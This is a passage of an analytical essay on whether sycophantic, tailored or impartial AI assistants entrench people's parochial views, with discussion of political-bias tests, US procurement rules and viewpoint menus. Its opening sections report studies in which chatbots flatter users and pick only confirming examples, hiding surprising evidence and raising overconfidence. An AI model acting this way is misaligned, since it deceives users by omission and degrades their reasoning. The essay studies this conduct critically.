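Experiments give some support to the idea that tailored AI reinforces people's existing views. According to Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Rathje and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) found that brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterward. They rated the sycophantic responses as better in quality and were more willing to use them again, much like the people in Cheng and colleagues' study whom a chatbot supported in personal quarrels.

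Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen to someone who reasons well and doesn't want flattery. Suppose a person is trying to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. She thinks a narrow rule, "even numbers rising by two", and a broad rule, "even numbers", are equally likely. Suppose the narrow rule allows 10 sequences and the broad rule allows 100. If her assistant shows her 8, 10, 12 and she believes it picked a valid sequence at random, she should become 91% confident in the narrow rule, because that sequence is ten times as likely under it. A second example of the same kind should take her to 99%. But if the assistant picked both sequences because they fit her guess, they are no evidence about which rule is right.

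In the experiment, 557 people played this game with chatbots built on GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot gave them a new sequence between rounds.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
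| At random among even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one that Batista and Griffiths had instructed to confirm people's guesses. It raised people's confidence by only about 5 points, while random sequences lowered it by 57. Its main effect was therefore to keep people from seeing numbers that would have surprised them, which suggests that it removed a reason to change their minds more than it reinforced their beliefs. People who saw random sequences were the most likely to leave before giving a final rating, but only 16% did, too few to explain such a large difference.

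The result comes from a number game with low stakes, and Batista and Griffiths don't know whether it extends to politics. Political beliefs may be harder to shift, but companies may also train their models more heavily to avoid offending people about politics. Examples can't settle how much a refugee's interests should count, but they can change what a person believes about refugees. Someone who suspects that most refugees come for welfare payments might ask for examples, get several true ones, and become more confident, even though a few examples don't show why most refugees come.

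The experiment also lasted a median of about five minutes, and participants had nobody else to ask. In ordinary life, people can talk to relatives, read the news or meet a refugee. An assistant that hides surprising evidence holds their views in place only if they don't find that evidence elsewhere. One of the most important unknowns in premise 5 is therefore how much people use assistants instead of other sources, rather than alongside them.

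### Favoritism as a custom

Parochialism also persists because it can be sensible when everyone else is parochial. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe values and institutions that keep each other in place. If officials and employers favor their own relatives, a person who treats everyone alike loses out, so she favors her relatives too, which helps keep the system as it is. In a survey Kazeev and Phan cite, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections.

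Kazeev and Phan argue that AI which follows local preferences would strengthen customs such as favoritism in hiring by expressing them fluently and authoritatively. It could write a letter asking a cousin for a job and explain why hiring works this way. They say a system that reproduces every group's view of outsiders offers a choice of biases instead of removing bias.

This is an argument, not experimental evidence. The applicant might have written to her cousin without help, in which case the AI changed little. The AI would prolong the custom only if it made favoritism easier, more common or more respectable. An assistant could do that for people who had felt uneasy about favoritism, because it can supply a justification to anyone who asks.

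Their remedy would not guarantee moral impartiality. They want companies to train AI to work competently while staying accurate, honest and lawful, whatever users prefer. This would rule out helping with a bribe. But they would let AI adapt to local values on questions where no outside standard shows that one side is right, such as whether to put economic growth ahead of conservation. How much a country owes to refugees seems to be such a question, so an assistant could meet all their requirements and still give foreigners' interests very little weight.

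### AI that moves people away from their own side

People also adopt views from AI that doesn't share their politics. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington, who studied how biased chatbots affect their users, says that after a few interactions people became more likely to mirror the model's bias, "regardless of initial partisanship" (quoted in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, 2026). Similarly, in the fact-checking study by He and colleagues, people trusted corrections from chatbots on either side. The influence can also be hard to notice. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research in which a model's writing suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored them.

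Fisher's result is evidence that AI can change people's political views. It doesn't refute premise 5, which concerns AI that takes its values from the user, because Fisher's models had a bias of their own. But it makes the choice between impartial and tailored AI more important. If people tend to adopt the views of whatever AI they use, an impartial assistant could make them less parochial, and using a tailored one would mean missing that chance.

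An analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times suggests that today's assistants don't entrench partisans' views. Hvylya reports that he had chatbots discuss 61 topics from a large US election survey with simulated users. Half of the users had no political background, and the other half had profiles based on real Americans' beliefs. Grok drew users toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew them toward the center-left. On average, all four moved hardline partisans away from the extremes, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

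Burn-Murdoch suggests that AI companies, unlike social media platforms, compete to be accurate and can face liability for harmful content. UnHerd (2026) called his analysis "at best, questionable" as social science. Its most important limitation for premise 5 is that it used a language model to play partisans instead of studying real people. A model playing a hardliner may give way to a reasonable argument much more readily than a real hardliner would, so the analysis is better evidence of what chatbots say to partisans than of what partisans believe afterward.

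Even if chatbots moderate people's views, that wouldn't necessarily make people more morally impartial. A chatbot that draws everyone toward the political center would make a hardliner less hostile to foreigners, but it would also lead someone who values foreigners and compatriots equally to care less about foreigners. The center also differs between countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes nearly 150,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues before Sweden's parliamentary election. The models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, except Grok, which deviated most on migration, crime and gender. We can't tell from a model's place on the Swedish political spectrum how much weight it gives to migrants' interests.

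### Talking with a simulated opponent

AI can also expose people to a source of change they would otherwise avoid, such as the views of political opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,960 American partisans, many of whom talked to a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. The researchers first measured how much people dislike such conversations by having participants choose between talking about immigration for three minutes and thinking about their own death for some length of time. On average, participants found talking with a real opponent as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes for talking with an AI opponent.

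In another experiment, 500 people talked with the chatbot for ten minutes about environmental policy. Their estimates of the other party's views became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their feelings toward the other party warmed by 4.3 points out of 100. Both versions of the chatbot held more extreme positions than the real partisans they represented. But Democrats had underestimated Republicans' support for green products so much that talking with even an exaggerated Republican chatbot made their estimates more accurate.

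The conversations had a small effect on behavior. In a further experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues let people choose whether to spend three minutes talking to a real member of the other party or thinking about death. Of those who had just discussed immigration with the simulated opponent, 67% chose the real conversation, compared with 61% of those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot.

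Most of the warmth faded within a week. In the final experiment, a five-minute talk made Democrats 9.8 points warmer toward Republicans than the cats-and-dogs chat did. A week later, the difference was about 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the main analysis. In another analysis, based on how people ranked relative to each other, about a fifth of the effect remained.

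This fading weakens the evidence on both sides. If the effect of one conversation with a simulated opponent wears off in a week, the effect of one with a flattering assistant may too, and most sycophancy experiments measured people soon after a single session. The difference between the two may therefore come from repetition. People return to a supportive assistant in ordinary use, but they have to decide to talk with a simulated opponent, and they still find it unpleasant.

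Changes in factual belief may last longer than changes in feeling. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If perceived threats drive exclusion, as Buchanan and Powell argue, then an assistant that corrects false claims that outsiders are dangerous could do lasting good without arguing for equal concern. An assistant that softened those corrections to please the user would lose that benefit.

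The opponents in these experiments were fellow citizens, so warmth toward them doesn't show concern for foreigners. A Democrat who comes to understand Republican views on immigration might even give immigrants' interests less weight. A closer test of premise 5 would have people use tailored, ordinary or impartial assistants for several months and then measure how much they would give up to help people abroad. No study discussed here has done this.

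### When one AI learns from everyone

Feedback between people and AI can also lock in a belief when everyone uses the same system. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, define lock-in as a state where some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They suggest it could arise because people count their own opinions twice. A user tells the AI what she believes, the AI learns from her and many others, and she then treats its answer as independent support.

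In their model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate some quantity. Each person makes her own measurements, which contain random errors, and combines them with what the AI tells her. The AI learns only from the people. If λ₁ is how much it trusts each person's belief and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI's, then the group settles on a false answer whenever

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

A trust of 1 means considering another's belief as reliable as one's own. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2 in each direction, the left side of the inequality is 4, so the group becomes increasingly confident in a false answer. If the left side is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

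Qiu and colleagues say that personalizing AI would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula suggests that the small ones are harder to lock into a false belief. For one person with her own AI and the same levels of trust, it gives 0.04, far below the lock-in threshold of 1. Lock-in would require at least one of them to trust the other more than itself. A sycophantic assistant might trust the user that much, because it takes the user's opinion as its guide, but a cautious user could still prevent lock-in by giving the assistant's agreement little weight.

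Their simulation also concerns a shared AI. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions on a question from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people then updated their views. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. On one question, the average moved from near the middle to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because one model played every part, some of this agreement may come from the model's own tendencies rather than the feedback.

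Qiu and colleagues analyzed real users' messages in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Bisbee and colleagues also used. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in the messages were. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. By the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates, which would fit the idea that new versions had learned users' opinions and were repeating them. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed toward less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

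Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. Something else might have changed at the time of the updates, and the range of concepts might have narrowed because people were asking about fewer subjects, not because they agreed more.

These results are weak evidence for premise 5, because tailored AI would tend to keep groups different, while Qiu and colleagues describe groups becoming alike. A country where nationalists and cosmopolitans each keep their views for a century would have entrenched values without losing any diversity. The model is more useful as a warning about one AI serving everyone.

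### The danger of one impartial AI

If everybody used the same impartial assistant, its makers' mistakes would reach everybody. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, worries that a consensus produced by AI could come with a new kind of groupthink. Similarly, when Tomašev and colleagues add values set by the developer to their model, those values pull all users toward the same point and reduce the differences between communities, even if people have little influence on one another.

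A company might, for example, build an assistant that counts all human beings equally and animals not at all. It could make people less parochial toward foreigners. But whenever a user began to wonder whether animals matter, it would steer her back to the view that they don't. If later generations decided that animals do matter, the assistant would have delayed that discovery everywhere at once. Several assistants with different values would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

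The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this kind of diversity in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, and that anyone who suppresses it assumes they can't be wrong. Even a mostly false opinion may contain part of the truth that the popular one lacks. And if nobody challenges a true opinion, people come to hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. The last point applies to impartiality too. A population that gave foreigners' interests equal weight only because its AI assistant did might abandon the idea as soon as a persuasive leader attacked it.

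Mill's argument supports tailored AI less clearly than it might seem to. He valued different opinions because people can correct their errors by testing one opinion against another. Users with tailored assistants keep their different opinions but may rarely test them. Mill also thought that people should hear arguments from those who really believe them, so a simulated opponent would be a poor substitute for a real one. The experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that a simulated opponent is better than none, and that it might lead some people to talk with a real one.

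Much also depends on whether the shared AI is impartial or only reflects average opinion. Suppose 90 of 100 people are at 0.8 on the earlier scale, and 10 dissenters are at 0 because they count outsiders equally. As before, each person moves 5% of the way toward the assistant each round, with no other influences.

| Assistant | Majority after 20 rounds | Dissenters after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
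| Shared, at the average opinion of 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Shared, impartial at 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Exact mirror for each person | 0.80 | 0 |

The assistant with the average view hardly changes the majority's views but pulls dissenters more than halfway to the majority's original position. For outsiders, this could be worse than tailoring, because those dissenters might have persuaded everyone else. Training one model on everyone's pooled ratings could have this effect, although it would also bring rival systems closer together politically.

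The impartial assistant does best in the table because the example assumes that 0 is the right answer and that the assistant's makers know it. Abolitionists had to convince societies in which many educated people denied that enslaved people's interests counted equally. A company in such a society might have left those interests out even if it sincerely tried to build an impartial assistant. Tailored assistants would have helped slaveholders defend slavery, but also helped abolitionists write their pamphlets.

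If moral progress needs dissenters as well as impartial judgment, the assistant that best reduces parochialism now may not be the best for finding future errors. A shared impartial assistant would need to present serious objections to its own values, and its makers would need to revise those values when the objections were good. Tailoring protects dissenters with less risk of spreading one company's mistake, and it serves the autonomy that defenders of tailoring value. But dissent corrects a majority only if the majority hears it. In the example, assistants that exactly mirror their users let the ten dissenters keep their view but give the other ninety people no reason to move toward it.

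## Whether an impartial default can survive in the market

A shared impartial assistant can widen people's concern only if they keep using it. Nearly all the evidence on user retention is about politically neutral assistants, so this section starts with them. A company might keep a neutral default because its product is better than its rivals', large buyers want neutrality, taking sides would damage its reputation, it has promised to be neutral, or the law requires it.

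### Better products and mixed audiences

In the earlier calculation, a large enough lead in quality kept users who would have preferred an assistant that shared their politics. But a company with the best model often sells it to other businesses. A footnote in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) exempts API customers, who build Claude into their own products, from the company's standards of political balance. They may set Claude up to reflect their own values, as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy. A partisan seller can therefore build its assistant on Claude and nearly match the quality of Anthropic's own. Anthropic gets paid either way, so its lead does more to protect its revenue than to preserve the neutral default.

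Organizations that buy one assistant for many people have a stronger reason to want neutrality. A company's employees vote for different parties, a school answers to parents who disagree with each other, and a bank's customer service assistant talks to customers of all political views. One partisan answer could hurt such a buyer more than many agreeable answers would help. Premises 1 and 2 of the larger argument are about people who pick an assistant because they agree with it, but employees usually get whatever their employer bought.

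How far this restrains a seller depends on how much of its revenue comes from such buyers. If they provide a share b of revenue and would all leave a partisan product, taking sides raises total revenue only if revenue from everyone else grows by more than b/(1 − b). That is 25% if b is 20%, 100% if b is 50%, and 400% if b is 80%. A company that sells mainly to businesses would find it very hard to justify taking sides, while one that depends on consumer subscriptions or advertising might be tempted.

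The calculation assumes that everyone gets the same version, but a company can sell organizations a neutral assistant and let its consumer app adapt to each user. Demand from organizations would then ensure that a neutral product exists, but not that people use it at home. However, a school might stop trusting the neutral version if newspapers reported that the consumer version flattered partisans. Some organizations, such as churches and political campaigns, also want an assistant with a viewpoint.

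### When users see a default as imposed

A default can offend many people at once, as Google's Gemini did in February 2024 when it generated historically inaccurate images of Nazis, America's Founding Fathers and US senators from the 1800s. Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias when it trained the model. Users who had asked for historical pictures got images that seemed to reflect Google's views on diversity, and conservatives accused the company of having a "woke" agenda.

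Gemini also drew criticism that month for refusing to judge. Someone asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that both were bad and that people should decide for themselves. Free Systems notes that Google quickly fixed this answer. So a default can put users off by pushing a disputed value when they want facts, or by withholding a judgment that almost everyone shares.

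These accounts don't include figures on how many people stopped using Gemini. The political damage from the mistake is easier to see. When President Trump signed an order on federal AI purchases 17 months later, its first example of ideological bias was a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. Dissatisfied users also have alternatives, such as Arya and Truth Search.

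By June 2026, Gemini presented both sides more often than any other model in the Washington Post's test. The 2024 backlash may have contributed, but the test doesn't show that it did.

Backlash mostly follows answers that users dislike and can share. A conservative may post a screenshot of a progressive lecture but has little reason to complain about a conservative answer. Fear of backlash can therefore lead a company to choose quiet personalization over an openly partisan default, because personalization offends fewer people. Users do sometimes object to agreement, as the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows, but the flattery in that case was crude.

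A morally impartial assistant could face the same kind of backlash, although weighing everyone's interests equally doesn't require inaccurate pictures of the Founding Fathers. A user who asks about tariffs and gets a paragraph on foreign workers might feel that the company is preaching to him, even if every sentence is true.

### OpenAI's test of political bias

Developers' own commitments could sustain neutrality even where users would reward agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of how well their models meet their own standards for neutrality. Their reasons are both principled and commercial, since they want people of all political views to trust their assistants.

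OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one refers to an invasion and asks why the military isn't protecting the border. A version of GPT-5 checks each answer for five faults.

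| Fault | What it means |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting her words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Echoing the user's political stance and amplifying it |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Favoring one legitimate view when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer |
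| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a good reason |

The grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where lower means less bias. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier models, the worst of which were o3 at 0.138 and GPT-4o at 0.107. All the models showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, with charged liberal questions having the largest effect.

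OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This number is small partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Because user escalation counts as a fault, the test can detect an assistant that adopts the slant of a question. But the test varies the wording of questions, not the information the assistant has about the person asking. An assistant that has a record of a user's politics could give her a slanted answer to a neutral question and still do well on the test.

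### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

Anthropic's test pairs requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican. The main score measures whether the model helps equally well with both. A model would score low if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers. It also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused.

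| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused | Ran with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – | No |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% | Yes |

Anthropic considers the top four models about equal. It also found that system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness, and Claude's prompt included instructions to be balanced. GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions.

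A high score doesn't show that an assistant resists tailoring. An assistant that wrote an equally strong case for whichever side the user favored would get full marks, even if it never mentioned the other side. The figures for opposing views come closer to measuring balance, but many of the requests called for one-sided writing, so a low figure may not be a fault. The test also uses single requests, so it can't show how an assistant responds after a user has talked about her politics for an hour.

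### Who should do the grading

Andrew Hall's main objection in Free Systems is that both companies use their own models as judges. A model with a political lean may not detect the same lean in an answer, just as partisans rarely think of themselves as biased. Hall and his coauthors also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He doubts that the public would trust a company that grades itself, even if the ratings were accurate.

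Anthropic anticipated part of this objection by repeating some of its grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two models differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

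This check makes it less likely that Claude favors its own answers. The two graders could still share a bias, which is plausible because people see a left-wing slant in most leading models. If Claude and GPT-5 both treat a mildly liberal answer as neutral, they will agree on the wrong grade.

Among human judges, Republicans and Democrats disagree about how slanted an answer is. Hall accepts that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer. He wants companies to measure slant by asking a representative sample of the public, which would make the result more legitimate but would also make neutrality depend on prevailing opinion.

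Brookings complains that outsiders can't tell how the companies built their tests or whether a company could game them. The complaint applies more to OpenAI, which has published sample questions but no way to repeat the test, than to Anthropic, which has released its dataset and its instructions to the graders.

Both tests are from 2025, but Anthropic still included a section on political bias and even-handedness in a 2026 report on a newer model. Both companies did worse in The Washington Post's test of newer models, though that test required very short answers.

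Publishing a test makes it more embarrassing for a company to abandon neutrality, because outsiders can ask why the scores fell or disappeared. But nothing compels a company to keep publishing, and it can meet a commitment measured by these tests while personalizing in ways the tests don't detect.

### The US order against "woke AI"

The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into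 a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The order doesn't cover what companies sell to the public, and its text expresses reluctance to regulate AI in the private market. It therefore influences consumer products only if companies prefer to build one model for everybody.

The order's idea of neutrality is one-sided, because the only ideology it names is one that conservatives oppose. It counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of that ideology. Brookings sees the order as pressure to move models toward conservative beliefs in the name of neutrality.

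The exception for judgments that users prompt leaves a lot of room for tailoring. It clearly allows a user to ask for the conservative case on abortion. It may also allow a model with a built-in ideology if the company discloses it, since the order lets vendors be transparent by publishing a system prompt or similar documents. The text is unclear on whether a user who mentioned her politics three weeks ago has "prompted" an answer that agrees with her. Because the ban covers only judgments that developers intentionally encode, it may not apply to a model that learned from people's ratings to agree with them.

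Free Systems reads the federal guidance as encouraging models to infer what users want and serve them ideological content to match. The wording doesn't encourage this, but it doesn't forbid it either.

### From the order to contracts

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets out how agencies should apply the order. It repeats both principles and the exception but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. A vendor that refuses to correct violations can lose its contract.

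In March 2026, Merve Hickok objected in Lawfare that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny (Hickok 2026). Hall's objection to self-grading therefore applies to federal purchasing too. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has since moved away from the language of neutrality. It published a draft contract clause in March 2026, revised it in June and issued a final version on September 28. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the final clause replaces the two principles with a single duty to make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause no longer bans partisan or ideological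 judgments. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using one at any time.

The clause took effect on October 19, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow. The next day, the Pentagon issued guidance that kept both original principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance requires compliance with the order and the OMB memo but lets officials adapt the contract language to each purchase. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that seems to break the rules. In late October 2026, the order was still in force, but federal buyers were writing it into contracts in different ways.

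Critics of the earlier drafts welcomed GSA's retreat but remained wary. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that people could understand "ideological content" very differently. She worries that officials could use the term to reject companies whose answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did, but still leaves some.

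Brookings found no evidence in late 2025 that mainstream assistants other than Grok had become more conservative in response to the change of government. That was before OMB issued its guidance, so the finding is little evidence of how the contracts will affect assistants. A law of this kind also supports neutrality only while the government wants it and defines it fairly. A later administration could keep the same contract language and decide that different opinions count as ideological.

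### A menu of viewpoints

A company might try to keep a neutral default and satisfy people who want something else by letting them openly choose a viewpoint. OpenAI already lets users adjust ChatGPT's tone and write their own instructions. The company promises in *Intellectual freedom by design* that these controls change how ChatGPT communicates facts, not the facts themselves.

Hall goes further and proposes a menu of political perspectives. He built a web app in which Gemini first answers a political question neutrally, following instructions adapted from those Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give their own models. The user can then choose an answer from an ideological persona, such as a libertarian or a MAGA supporter. Hall also sketched three ways to build this choice into an ordinary chatbot.

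| Design | What the user sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | A neutral answer, then an offer of analysis from a named viewpoint | Users may rarely accept |
| Side by side | Answers from different viewpoints together | More to read, and someone has to pick the viewpoints |
| Marketplace | A list of personas to choose from before talking about politics | A nuisance for people who mostly ask about other things, and easy to forget afterward |

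Hall, who discloses that he consults for Meta, suggests that political groups could write or approve the personas, since a company might produce a caricature. The personas could also come from an open marketplace, where the company would have to rank submissions, or be based on the published work of well-known politicians. He presents all this as a prototype. He wants companies to measure how much use they would lose by asking people to choose, and whether people learn more from an open choice than from quiet personalization.

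Whether the menu works could depend on how inconvenient it is to use. In the earlier calculation, a neutral assistant with a quality lead of 0.3 lost 40% of its users to a personalized rival that matched everyone exactly. If the neutral assistant adds a menu that also offers an exact match, and using the menu reduces its value to the user by 0.1, nobody leaves, because a user who opens the menu still gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 more than the rival offers. If the inconvenience reduced the value by more than 0.3, everyone who would have left without the menu would still leave.

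But the menu is now the best choice for the 80% of users whose political distance from the default lowers its value to them by more than 0.1. With these numbers, the company keeps all its customers, but the neutral default remains the best choice for only 20% of them, and twice as many people get tailored answers as before.

This result depends on people wanting agreement. If they prefer balanced answers, as the ratings of unslanted answers suggest, few will open the menu, and the default might have survived without it. Even a seldom-used menu would give the company a reply to those who accuse it of imposing its views.

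Tailoring the assistant openly has value, even if it doesn't reduce the amount of tailoring. The user knows that she is getting one side, and auditors can test a persona as easily as any other partisan assistant. The side-by-side design would also show her what the other side thinks. These advantages fade if the assistant applies her choice to every later conversation, because she would then have a partisan assistant that she may have forgotten choosing.

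A menu of personas does little for people outside the political community that writes it. If US political groups supply the personas, each will reflect the concerns of an organized group of Americans. Only Americans who already care about refugees abroad or future generations would write a persona for them. A company could add a persona that weighs everyone's interests equally, but the users most likely to choose it would be those who already care about outsiders and so need it least.

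### Neutrality without equal concern

Most of the forces that protect a neutral default would not protect a morally impartial one. Higher quality could protect either default, because users who need good code may put up with moral views they don't share. But an employer who buys neutrality to avoid complaints would probably get complaints about an assistant that argued for admitting more refugees. A federal official might call the same argument unsolicited ideological content.

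The companies' own standards could also count against a default of equal concern. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative, and to inform people without pushing them to question their views. An assistant that did both could explain the case for equal concern but could hardly urge it on a user who disagreed. If an answer to OpenAI's neutral question about the border concluded that a migrant's safety matters as much as a citizen's, OpenAI's grader would probably mark it down for seeming to express the model's own political opinion.

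These tests are also poorly suited to finding parochialism that both parties share. OpenAI drew its topics from the platforms of the major US parties and from prominent cultural issues, and Anthropic focused on current US politics. If Democrats and Republicans both ignore how a policy affects people abroad, an answer that does the same can still get an excellent score.

None of the user studies discussed here offered people a morally impartial assistant. Marraffini and colleagues measured something close to impartiality in models' answers, but not how users responded to those answers. A direct test would give people neutral, impartial and tailored assistants of equal quality, let them switch freely for several months, and include questions where any harm from the answer falls on people other than the user.

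Without such a test, the success of neutral assistants is weak evidence that impartial ones could succeed. A neutral assistant can present equal concern for outsiders as one view among several, so a user who rejects that view has no reason to leave. An impartial assistant has to act on that concern when it gives advice, and some users will object.
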